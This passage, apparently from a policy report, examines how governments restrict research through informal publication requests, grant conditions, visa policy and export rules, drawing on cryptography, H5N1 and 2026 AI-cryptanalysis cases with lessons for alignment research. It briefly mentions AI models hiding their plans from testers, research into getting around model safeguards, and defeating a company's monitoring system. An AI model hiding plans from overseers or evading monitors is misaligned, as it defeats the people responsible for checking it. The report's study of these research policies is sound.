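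Unlike the physicists of 1940, academic cryptographers in the 1970s did not want the same thing as their government, because their work was ending the NSA's long-held near-monopoly on the subject. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warned the institute that papers for a forthcoming symposium at Cornell might break the arms-export rules. Stanford took the warning seriously enough that Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, presented his students' work himself. The next year the government imposed secrecy orders on two cryptographic inventions, one of them by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and lifted them after protests.

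Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried negotiation. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with members from mathematics, computing and engineering societies, two university leaders as co-chairmen, and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system in preference to a compulsory one:

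- The NSA would tell authors and publishers what kinds of work concerned it and invite them to send manuscripts before publication.
- It would reply promptly, suggest changes, and explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed.
- If an author disagreed, a five-member advisory committee could look at the paper. The president's science adviser would choose three of the five from names supplied by the president of the National Academy of Sciences.
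- Nobody had to submit a paper, and nobody had to accept a change.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought even voluntary restraint would damage the field and that the NSA had not shown a need for it.

Authors sent the NSA dozens of papers over the first few years, and the agency asked for changes in only a handful. Academic cryptography kept growing, and its main annual conference, Crypto, held its first meeting in Santa Barbara in the summer of 1981. The arrangement still let the NSA see new work early, even when it raised no objection. The agency also had good reason to object rarely, since a few heavy-handed refusals would have ended the submissions.

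In his January 1982 speech to the AAAS, Inman suggested similar voluntary reviews for other subjects, including computer hardware and software, lasers and crop projections. He warned that the likely alternative was legislation, which would be more restrictive. Other fields did not adopt the reviews, and Congress did not pass such a law.

In 1989 the scheme broke down over one paper. Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox, had designed some fast new ciphers. Xerox sent his paper to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But outside reviewers already had copies, and one of them passed the paper to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. The government took no action against him. In the 1990s it relied mainly on export licences to control encryption, and cryptographers challenged those in court.

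### The H5N1 papers and the Dutch licence

In 2011 two research groups with US government funding found ways to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people in flu experiments. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*.

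US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not require the cuts. The journals were willing to consider them if the government could find a way to give the full details to the scientists and health officials who needed them.

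The government never set up such a system. It would have had to decide who qualified, in which countries, and how to stop recipients from passing the details on. The export rules made this harder. H5N1 was a controlled pathogen, and details that researchers deliberately withhold fall outside the exclusion. Sending them to a flu laboratory in Asia might therefore have required a licence, although publishing them openly would not have.

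Flu researchers meanwhile announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which they extended until January 2013. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position, voting to support publication unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months, about half a year later than they would have without the request, and with almost nothing withheld.

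The Dutch government relied on law instead of persuasion. Officials told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to *Science* would be an export of controlled technology under European Union rules and would require a licence. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012. Erasmus then challenged the requirement, since the European rules exempt "basic scientific research" and information in the public domain.

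A Dutch district court sided with the government in September 2013. It reasoned that Fouchier's work had a practical aim and so was not basic research, and that his method went beyond what others had already published. In 2015 an appeal court set the judgment aside on procedural grounds, because the government had granted the licence and Erasmus no longer had an interest in the outcome. The Dutch courts therefore never settled whether the government could require a licence for a journal article.

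The argument that defeated Erasmus in the district court would fail under the American rules, because the exclusion covers applied as well as basic research. A US official with the same worry would have had to show that Fouchier had accepted a restriction, or get the regulation changed. This difference matters for alignment researchers because most of their work has a practical aim.

### AI and cryptography in 2026

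The newest case involves companies. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it.

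The pause seems to have allowed an exception. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarises a German news report, says that the NSA wanted the two companies to do such research only through tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency. On those terms the research could continue, but the NSA would know about it and most of the companies' own staff would be excluded.

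It is hard to tell how fully the companies complied. Press reports described pauses at all three, but VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had stopped. A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December (Anthropic 2026) did not mention a pause. The two companies said they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also defended the research on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

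The companies handled two sets of results differently. The first was a group of theoretical papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. According to Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), Anthropic shared these privately with several cryptographers in November. Anthropic also gave drafts to the US government. It published the papers on 30 November, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new group of more than 20 cryptographers, reported the same day that it had found no practical danger to current standards. This is roughly how the 1981 study group had hoped review would work, except that academics did much of the reviewing.

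The other set concerns encryption already in use, and it remains secret. The NSA was referring to it on 2 December when it warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some encryption systems. According to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, the agency and two other federal offices added that AI did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat. Holding back the methods while organisations replace vulnerable systems is easy to defend. Security researchers also withhold details of software flaws, normally until a deadline. The companies have given no date for publishing the methods, although they plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

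The arrangement may soon become more formal. On 6 December, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering restrictions on AI-powered cryptography (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Hindustan Times, 2026). The ideas reportedly included requiring security clearances for people doing the work and giving the agency a first look at findings. A first look would resemble the 1981 review, but a clearance requirement would go much further, because the US government rarely clears foreign citizens. A university group that accepted the requirement would be restricting who could take part, and could lose the exclusion as a result.

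#### Effects on university cryptographers

The early December reports describe requests to companies and none to a university. Academics still feel some effects, because they cannot check results they cannot see. The review group urged the companies to share more, including which systems they had tried and failed to break and how much effort they had spent. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces that appeal in the newsletter post *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, along with complaints that weeks of secrecy about the lattice papers had caused needless panic.

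University cryptographers could also lose some of the help they get from commercial AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Developing such attacks is a normal part of academic cryptography, because researchers come to trust a cipher when attacks on it fail. A commercial model may therefore refuse to help a professor even though no official has asked the professor for anything. The same could happen in alignment research, where many teams study how to get around the safeguards on commercial models.

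*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) offers a compromise. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, welcomes closer coordination between the companies, security agencies and academics, and thinks discoveries that threaten systems in use must be disclosed with care. But she objects to slowing the research itself. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though the distinction between delaying publication and pausing research doesn't depend on her authority. If publication is delayed, the government's own defenders still have the knowledge, which they would lack if the research were paused.

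The timing supports her argument. In July, months before the pauses became public, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes (quoted in Willison, 2026). The world was in the middle of choosing and installing new encryption standards, so a flaw found then would be easier to fix than one found later.

### Why requests fail

A request binds only the people who receive it and agree. In 1939 a single group in Paris undid Szilard's plan. Cryptography is even harder to contain, because most public expertise in designing and breaking ciphers is outside the United States, largely in Europe, according to a later National Academies report on encryption. American companies currently lead in the AI models that make the new discoveries, which might provide some time. But Anthropic and OpenAI themselves pointed out that laboratories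 outside the United States also do research.

If a result exposes a weakness that defenders can repair within a year, delaying publication by a year does most of the good that secrecy can do. The graphite measurement was also useful only briefly, because the rival needed it early or not at all. Alignment results will often fit this pattern badly. A way to defeat one company's monitoring system might justify a short delay while the company fixes it, but a general method for detecting deception in AI models will probably stay useful for years, and delaying it slows the people who need it for defence.

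Because these requests have no legal force, researchers who comply with them also lack legal protection. A researcher can ask a judge whether the government had the power to issue a formal order, but one who agrees to a request over the phone has nothing to appeal. To bring a case, she would probably have to show that the official had threatened her, and a tactful official would avoid doing that. The 1981 scheme at least provided a committee to hear disagreements, and in 2012 the public knew roughly what the advisory board wanted and why. In 2026 the talks stayed secret for months. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines and occasionally slows unreleased AI models more than the public knows, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei nevertheless approves of how the government handled the encryption problem, but outsiders have little evidence for judging whether that approval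 is deserved.

Universities are in a weaker position than the companies when handling these requests. A large AI company has lawyers in Washington and regular contact with the agencies. A doctoral student asked to delay a thesis chapter has a deadline to meet and relies on a supervisor who may already have agreed to the delay. A university can reduce the problem by requiring that any such request go through its research office in writing. The office can then ask for the legal basis and an end date, and there will be a record if the matter reaches a court.

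Compliance is also uneven. Researchers who cooperate give up publications and perhaps priority, while a rival who ignores the request gets the credit. The 1940 committee dealt with this by preserving the date of submission, a simple measure that later schemes could copy. Leaks are harder to prevent as more people learn the secret. In late November 2026 Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's lattice work, posted the title of the main paper in scrambled form, and by the next morning someone had unscrambled it. Rumours that AI had cracked encryption were already spreading. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that cryptocurrency prices plunged, and that by 5 December a US official was telling the public there was no need to hoard food.

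## Restriction through research funding and visas

A researcher can refuse an agency's informal request and keep their grant, but if the agency makes the request a condition of the grant, refusing means losing the money. The government also decides which foreign scientists may enter the country. By setting terms for funding and entry, it can reshape a field without banning any papers, and it made considerable use of these powers in 2025 and 2026, in peacetime.

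No scientist has a right to a research grant, and a government can reasonably choose whom and what it funds. The disputes are over funding terms that also restrict what researchers publish, whom they hire, and whom their colleagues work with on projects funded by others. Federal agencies have four tools for imposing such restrictions, and some weaken a project's legal protection much more than others.

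| Tool | What the researchers give up | Effect on the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before publication | Control over what they publish | Under the EAR, lost for anything the sponsor holds back; under the ITAR, lost for the project |
| Limits on foreign staff | The choice of who joins the team | Usually lost with a private sponsor; with a federal sponsor, the EAR exclusion survives only if the team obeys the limits and may publish |
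| Bars on named partners | Joint work with listed institutions and their employees | Probably survives, because the team can still publish |
| Loss of eligibility | Future awards, sometimes for a whole university | None, because the threat works without any clause |

### Approval before publication

The Pentagon's contracting rules have long included a standard clause, "Disclosure of Information" (252.204-7000), that forbids contractors to release unclassified information about a contract without the contracting officer's written approval. A project is exempt if the contracting officer has determined in writing that it is fundamental research. A professor's own judgment is not enough, so a university needs that determination before it signs.

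Suppose an alignment group takes Pentagon money to study whether AI models hide their plans from testers. Its contract has the clause requiring approval before publication but no determination that the work is fundamental research, so the team lacks the freedom to publish that the exclusion requires. The contracting officer later approves the paper but cuts the pages that explain how the test works, which lets the agency keep them out of print without classifying them. Sending those pages to a colleague at Oxford would break the contract and might also bring export penalties.

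NSDD-189 was meant to rule out this kind of control, but a university cannot enforce it. A university's best chance to object is before signing, when it can still ask for different wording or decline.

### Stanford v. Sullivan

In 1989 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered a contract worth about $1.5 million for research on a device that helps a failing heart to pump. The contract required researchers to notify the agency 45 days before they published preliminary findings, and the contracting officer could block publication. The grounds for blocking it included the risk that people might act on mistaken conclusions and the risk of harm to the agency. Stanford University refused the clause, and the NIH gave the contract to another university. Stanford sued, and in 1991 Judge Harold Greene of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the clause violated the First Amendment.

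The government had relied on *Rust v. Sullivan*, decided a few months earlier, in which the Supreme Court let it forbid family-planning clinics to give advice on abortion within a programme it funded. Greene thought the clinics' position was different because their staff could still talk about abortion outside the programme, while Stanford's researchers could not discuss their own findings in any capacity if the contracting officer objected. He also found the grounds for blocking a paper so vague that officials could stop almost anything, and he relied on a passage in *Rust* that recognised universities as a traditional sphere of free expression.

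The ruling is persuasive, but no judge has to follow it, because a federal trial court's decision does not bind other courts or even other judges on the same court. The Supreme Court has since supported part of the ruling's reasoning. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it held that the government may use funding conditions to define the programme it pays for, but not to control what recipients say outside it. A new case would probably depend on whether a scientist's paper about a funded experiment is speech inside or outside the programme.

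A wartime government would also have a stronger reason than the NIH had, which was to protect patients from premature findings. The Pentagon could argue that a paper would help the enemy, and it could cite *Snepp v. United States* (1980), in which the Supreme Court enforced a CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review. Universities would answer that Frank Snepp, unlike a professor on an open grant, had held a position of trust with access to secrets. That argument is good for most alignment projects, but it is weaker if the agency has given the team classified briefings or confidential data about a weapon.

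How much *Stanford* helps also depends on how the agency drafts the clause. The case would help most against an open-ended veto, and less against a 30-day review that ends with advice or against a clause that protects only information the government supplied.

Stanford also had the money and the will to litigate. A university that sues over a lost award may wait years, and another university will often accept the terms in the meantime, as one did in Stanford's case. In August 2025 the Supreme Court made cancelled grants harder to recover. In an emergency order in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, it indicated that researchers must seek that money in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly hears claims for payment, rather than in a federal district court.

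### Limits on foreign staff

An agency can keep foreign nationals off a project by including a clause in the grant or contract that requires its approval for each one. Since 2008 the Pentagon has told its programme managers not to use such clauses for unclassified fundamental research, and the federal government has mostly turned to disclosure requirements instead.

The main instrument is National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which President Trump signed on 14 January 2021, in the last week of his first term. The White House's *NSPM-33* (2021) acknowledges that much government-supported research is broadly shared and includes fundamental research. It requires researchers to disclose foreign positions and support, and universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding to run research-security programmes. The Biden administration accepted the memorandum's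 premise and issued guidance to agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* lists the measures that grew out of the memorandum and related laws, including compulsory training and bans on joining certain foreign talent recruitment programmes, through which foreign governments reward scientists for bringing them expertise.

Although none of these rules excludes anyone for being Chinese, they make a scientist with Chinese ties riskier to employ, because the university pays if the paperwork is wrong. In August 2026 Ohio State University agreed to a $2.1 million settlement over civil allegations that it had failed to disclose employees' affiliations with Chinese institutions on projects for NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), according to Military Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026).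 An investigator who reads about such a settlement may decide to leave a Chinese applicant off a project. If the investigator does this to satisfy a sponsor, the project may also lose the fundamental research exclusion.

Congress considered but did not adopt a draft amendment to the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 that would have gone further. It would have required universities to identify researchers who did Pentagon-funded work "relating to" items under dual-use export controls. According to Mayer Brown, universities would have had to track those researchers after they left and report to the Commerce Department any later work with designated foreign entities. The researchers would have had their own reporting duties. Because the duties depended on the subject of the research, they could have applied to a team whose results were all published and outside the EAR.

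### Bars on named partners

Section 1286 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019 required the Pentagon to work with universities to prevent unwanted technology transfer and to publish a list of foreign institutions of concern. For several years the list was mainly a warning. Congress turned the list into a funding rule in Section 238 of the act for fiscal 2025, and extended the rule to fiscal 2026 money in Section 215 of the next act.

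The Pentagon may not award a university a grant or contract "for the specific purposes of conducting fundamental research in collaboration with a covered entity", a rule quoted in a law-firm analysis on Mondaq (2026). A covered entity is an academic institution on the latest list or anyone it employs. An assistant secretary can waive the ban case by case, but only if the waiver serves US national security interests.

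The Pentagon describes the ban more broadly than Congress wrote it. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, the department may not fund fundamental research that "involves collaboration" with a listed entity or uses a listed entity's equipment. It adds that working with an individual affiliated with a listed institution "constitutes a compliance risk" and may harm a researcher's eligibility for federal funding. A professor who uses Pentagon money for one project and a foundation's money for a separate paper with a Shanghai colleague seems to comply with the statute, but might drop the paper after reading the department's warning.

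The department published the current list on 23 July 2026, naming 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. The University of Illinois counted more than 25 additions and told its researchers to exercise extreme caution. The additions include Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose Institute of Computing Technology is also listed by name. Fudan University and the University of Science and Technology of China are also on the list. Tsinghua University appears only through its Center for International Security and Strategy, and Peking University does not appear. A Pentagon-funded alignment team can therefore still write a paper with a Tsinghua computer scientist, if no other restriction applies, but not with one at Shanghai Jiao Tong.

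Nazak Nikakhtar, who chairs the national security practice at the law firm Wiley, thought the July additions were typical. She says in *Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar Quoted by Kharon* (2026) that the government tends to use a new power of this type first on targets it can easily justify, to learn about the litigation risks and industry's reaction. In a war with China, the department could add the remaining universities through its ordinary updates, without a new vote in Congress. It would have to determine that they fit the statutory description, but few officials would find that difficult during a war.

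#### The National Science Foundation's letter

The NSF, the main federal funder of academic computer science, announced a wider ban on 8 July 2026. The law firm Steptoe summarises it on Mondaq (2026). Organisations may not use NSF money for research with entities on restricted-party lists kept by seven federal bodies, including the Departments of War, Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security. The ban also covers those entities' employees. Senior members of a funded team may not hold a post with a restricted entity or take research support from one.

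The NSF intends to enforce the ban by requiring an administrator and the project's senior scientists to each certify that they comply when a university submits a proposal. A reckless false certification can lead to liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government, or a whistleblower suing on its behalf, recover damages and penalties. The letter does not define "research collaboration". Steptoe advises universities to check joint publications, visiting scholars and shared data, and warns that buying standard research tools from a listed company might count as collaboration. The NSF said it intends to apply the ban in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, but gave no exact start date. Steptoe could not tell whether the ban would cover grants already running.

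The NSF ban has a weaker legal basis than the Pentagon's. Congress enacted the Pentagon ban, so it falls within NSDD-189's exception for statutes. Steptoe presents the NSF ban as a new agency policy and cites no statute that requires it. A university could argue that the NSF ban violates the directive. The NSF could reply that declining to pay for a collaboration does not restrict it, since the scientists can still seek funding elsewhere. That reply is reasonable for one grant, but it becomes less convincing as more agencies adopt the same ban and other funding runs out.

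Members of both chambers of Congress introduced a government-wide version, the Protecting American Research and Talent Act, in September 2025. It would stop all federal agencies from funding fundamental research done in collaboration with a covered entity, including any Chinese university that does research in support of national defence, whether or not it is listed. The bill had not become law when Mayer Brown reviewed it in March 2026. The NSF's letter would achieve part of the bill's purpose without an act of Congress.

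#### Effect on the exclusion

Agreeing not to work with a listed university probably leaves a project's results inside the exclusion. The team can still publish everything, scientists at the listed university can read the paper as soon as it appears, and Congress used the words "fundamental research" for the work it was regulating. There is some doubt, because a promise to keep certain people off a project could count as accepting a national security restriction. The Commerce Department could remove the doubt with a sentence of guidance.

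Open publication also makes these bans easy to enforce, because papers name their authors, affiliations and funders. In February 2026 two congressional chairmen wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor who also held a post at a Chinese research centre on the Section 1286 list. They had counted about 58 co-authored papers that acknowledged Energy Department support, 31 of them with that centre.

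### Loss of eligibility

In January 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, issued a security memorandum that tightened limits on fundamental research with certain foreign entities and increased the number of annual security reviews, according to AIP's *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026). Michael also ordered a damage assessment of selected cases, after a House committee had criticised Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese co-authors. Congress had already required periodic checks of awards and, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU), had also required the Pentagon to notify individuals it suspects of knowingly working with listed entities and give them a way to appeal.

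The August order threatened a much larger penalty. On 17 August the Department of War (2026) told 30 universities to audit their academic, financial and research ties with listed institutions and with organisations linked to "rebranded Confucius Institutes", successors to the Chinese government's language and culture centres. They had to assess the exposure of sensitive research, end problematic partnerships and report by 31 August. Universities that failed to do so would lose eligibility for future federal research funding, and the release did not limit the penalty to defence funding.

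The department did not name the universities. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Research-Security Audits at 30 Academic Institutions* gives a US official's list, which includes Harvard, MIT, Cornell and the University of California, Berkeley. The American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. Its vice president, Sarah Spreitzer, said in CityNews' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026) that the council had helped create the original list of foreign institutions, and that most of its members had since moved away from partnerships with them. She worried that the government would hold universities responsible for partnerships older than that list.

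All 30 complied. On 19 October the department announced that the audits had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", and it praised seven universities, including Penn State and Virginia Tech, for going beyond what it had asked. Some terminations were precautionary and concerned institutions not on the list. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions* (2026) reprints Michael's warning that other universities that fall short on research security are "on notice".

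The figure of 80 is hard to interpret because the release counts relationships, not research projects, and does not describe any of them. An "action" could be the end of a joint laboratory or of a dormant exchange agreement. The release gives no evidence that the ended partnerships had leaked anything. In only about nine weeks, the department's threat got every university to cut its ties, including some that no rule forbade, and no university went to court.

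Funding restrictions can affect alignment research that has no federal funding. A foundation may pay every salary in a small alignment group at Berkeley, but the university depends on federal grants, and its research office will not risk them for one workshop with a Chinese institute. Funding restrictions do not reach an independent nonprofit with no federal money and no host university, but the government can still restrict its members who need visas.

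### The visa policy on online content researchers

The Secretary of State can refuse entry to a noncitizen if the Secretary has reasonable ground to believe that the person's entry or activities would have potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences. A similar rule lets the government deport people already in the country. To protect speech, Congress barred the government from excluding or deporting people under these rules for beliefs, statements or associations that would be lawful in the United States, unless the Secretary personally determines that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake and notifies four congressional committees.

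In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio used this power to announce visa restrictions on foreigners involved in "censorship" of Americans. The State Department's early examples were foreign officials who threatened or fined US internet platforms. By December the department was applying the policy to researchers. It instructed consular officers by cable to check the work histories of applicants for the H-1B, the main work visa for skilled staff, for fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, and trust and safety work. If officers found any, they were to pursue a finding of ineligibility. Rubio also barred five people by name. One was Imran Ahmed, a lawful permanent resident who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that documents hate and disinformation online.

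The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose roughly 500 members in 47 countries study the effects of technology on society, sued over the policy on 9 March 2026. Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended it on 14 July in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). He found that it probably violated the First Amendment because it penalised only one side of a public debate and did not threaten noncitizens who wanted platforms to remove less content.

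The government argued that the policy covered only people who helped foreign governments censor. Boasberg found that in the December cases the government had not tied any of the private researchers to a foreign government's power. The government also argued that courts must defer to the executive on who enters the country. Boasberg answered that this policy also affected people already living in the United States and burdened an American organisation's research, publishing and meetings. He left the government free to act against foreign officials who use state power to silence Americans.

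Boasberg's ruling is preliminary, and the case continues. His order suspends the policy itself, so it also helps people who do not belong to CITR. In the most recent ruling, on 4 November, the court granted CITR's request to clarify that a disputed provision, "paragraph 8", is also suspended, according to the docket on the *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* page of the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents CITR.

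Two other rulings from 2026 show the limits of this protection. In *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio*, a federal judge in the Northern District of California held on 28 August that the government may not use its visa-revocation and deportation powers to punish protected speech. One of the plaintiffs was a foreign student already in the country. People outside the United States are much less protected. In June the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Cali v. Trump* let the government enforce sanctions against Francesca Albanese, a United Nations expert living in Tunisia. Two of the three judges wrote that the First Amendment does not protect the speech of foreigners abroad. If the government appealed Boasberg's ruling, the same appeals court would hear the case. CITR's best answer would be that it is defending its own rights as an American organisation.

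### What a similar policy would do to alignment groups

Alignment groups recruit internationally and depend on conferences and visiting researchers, as CITR's members do. The December cable already came close to covering them, because it listed trust and safety work and compliance work, and many people who test AI models for dangerous behaviour have done one or the other at a company.

A policy targeting alignment research would probably do its damage long before anyone was deported. After the December cases, some of CITR's noncitizen members narrowed their research, stopped speaking in public or made plans to leave the country. The coalition suspended in-person events in the United States and planned a second 2026 summit at considerable cost. Its American members lost collaborators. *Protecting Science from Government Intimidation* (Matias, 2026) describes an early-career computer scientist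 who gave up international talks and changed research topics in the year before going on the job market. J. Nathan Matias, a Cornell professor who gave a declaration for CITR, is not a neutral observer. He cites a January 2026 survey in which 47 per cent of US researchers had reframed their work and 36 per cent had abandoned plans for at least one project because they feared negative consequences. The survey covered federal science policy in general, so it can't show how much of that was due to visas.

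Whether an alignment group could stop such a policy would depend on how the government chose its targets. If the State Department refused visas to researchers who argue that companies should slow down or accept outside testing, Boasberg's reasoning would apply almost exactly. A wartime government would more likely choose by nationality and field, for example by refusing all Chinese citizens who work on machine learning. Because such a rule would not target a viewpoint about AI, it would resemble the travel ban that the Supreme Court upheld in 2018, which Boasberg distinguished because it was neutral on its face and rested on a worldwide review. A closer precedent is President Trump's May 2020 suspension of entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military, which President Biden left in place.

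Ordinary student-visa rules also matter because many doctoral students spend a summer at an AI company. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security limited foreign students to internships that their degree programme requires of every student. A federal judge in Boston blocked the change on 17 November, a day after a colleague struck down a limit on how long foreign students may stay, according to *US judge blocks Trump policy restricting foreign student work options* (2026). The judge who blocked the internship change faulted the department for not acknowledging that it was changing a long-standing interpretation. The department could try again with a better explanation.

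A group that loses members to visa refusals can keep working with them remotely, because the exclusion lets it share fundamental research results with people abroad. Funding rules can prevent this. Suppose a Chinese doctoral student on a Pentagon-funded alignment project cannot renew her visa, goes home and takes a job at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Because the university is a listed institution, she becomes a covered entity as its employee. Her former supervisor may send her the finished paper, but cannot use a new Pentagon grant to work with her on another.

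## Restriction through export rules

A research group that takes no federal money avoids most funding conditions but must still follow export rules. Its fundamental research results fall outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) only because the Commerce Department wrote an exclusion for them. The department could narrow that exclusion or use other powers to bypass it. Those powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute that authorizes the EAR, and Commerce can use them without a war or a declared emergency.

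| Route | What Commerce must do first | Earliest start | Does the exclusion still protect results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the exclusion | Notify two committees of Congress and publish the new text | Day of publication | Only as far as the new text allows |
| Control a technology under section 1758 | Run an interagency review with a public comment period | Months or years | Yes |
| Send an "is informed" letter | Nothing in public | Same day | Yes, but not inputs or withheld findings |
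| Restrict what US persons do for certain foreign users | Issue a regulation or a letter | Same day | No, because the control applies to the help given |

The penalties are the same on every route. Someone who willfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil penalties, which do not require willfulness, can reach $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and Commerce raises the $300,000 limit for inflation. Commerce can also ban a person or university from exporting. The Act also punishes anyone who aids or permits a violation, so an investigator who approves a transfer can be liable along with the student who sends the file.

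### What the statute protects

ECRA does not mention fundamental research. Its text in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021) defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item", which is broad enough to include a research finding. It also counts the release of technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. Under the statute alone, Commerce could require a licence before a professor showed an unpublished result to a foreign student.

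The previous export statute was a little more helpful. In May 1983 a Senate committee, whose report is in the Reagan Library, added a statement of national policy supporting scientific communication. Congress enacted it in July 1985, two months before President Reagan signed NSDD-189. The statement, at *50 USC 4602*, committed the United States to sustaining scholars' ability to communicate their findings through publication, teaching and conferences, but only "in accordance with applicable provisions of law". It gave researchers no right to sue. Congress repealed the statement without replacing it when it passed ECRA in 2018.

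ECRA directs the president to maintain US leadership in science and to keep evaluating how controls affect it. A wartime official could cite the same words in favour of secrecy, arguing that rivals catch up faster if they can read American papers.

Section 4813(b) of title 50, part of ECRA, gives published work some protection. It bars Commerce from using the Act to control exports that the president cannot regulate under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), including "informational materials" such as publications. ECRA's section on emerging technologies repeats this limit. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* nonetheless treats it as one that the EAR lack. How far the limit covers technical papers is uncertain, because IEEPA's protection excludes information controlled under an earlier export statute, now repealed.

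The exclusion itself therefore rests only on the regulation. ECRA kept the existing EAR in force until Commerce changes them. The law did not prevent changes, and a 2018 analysis by the law firm Akin Gump, *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, found that it did not require any.

### Amending the exclusion

ECRA exempts Commerce from the usual requirements to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, and wait before putting the final version into effect. It also prevents courts from striking down Commerce's rules as arbitrary. These exemptions, codified at *50 U.S.C. § 4821*, remained in force in March 2026. A university could still argue in court that an amendment violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute.

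Commerce must notify the Senate banking committee and the House foreign affairs committee before it amends the exclusion, and explain its reasons. Congress set a minimum notice period of 30 days elsewhere in the Act, for licences to countries that support terrorism, but set none here, so a day's warning would apparently be enough. The exemption does not cover the general duty to publish rules in the Federal Register, so Commerce could not amend the exclusion secretly.

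The department acted this quickly in November 2026, with a rule on advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on the day of publication, 19 November, and allowed 60 days afterwards for public comment. It also amended part 734 of the EAR, which contains the exclusion, but none of the changes listed in the bureau's summary concerns fundamental research. Still, a university should read the current text of section 734.8 before relying on it, because the next amendment could also take effect on the day it is published.

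How much an amendment would restrict research depends on which section Commerce rewrites. If it amended only section 734.8, so that results in a named field, such as methods for controlling AI agents, no longer counted as fundamental research, a laboratory might need a licence to discuss unpublished findings with its Chinese members. It could still post the paper, because section 734.7 separately places published information outside the EAR. Such an amendment would push researchers to publish sooner, the opposite of what the department would want.

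To stop publication of the paper itself, Commerce would also have to change section 734.7, as it did in 2020 for computer files used to make guns. Such a change for an academic paper would run into ECRA's limit on informational materials and the First Amendment. A cautious official would therefore probably start with unpublished results. Even that would disrupt group meetings and draft-sharing in almost every large American computer science department.

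#### Attempts to tighten the text

The closest precedent dates from 2005, when Commerce asked for comments on changes to the deemed-export rules that its inspector general had recommended. One change would have based the licence requirement on a person's country of birth, so that a Canadian citizen born in Iran would have counted as Iranian. Another would have replaced "and" with "or" in the definition of technology for the "use" of equipment, so that any one of the six activities listed there would have met it. Teaching a foreign student to operate a controlled instrument could then have required a licence.

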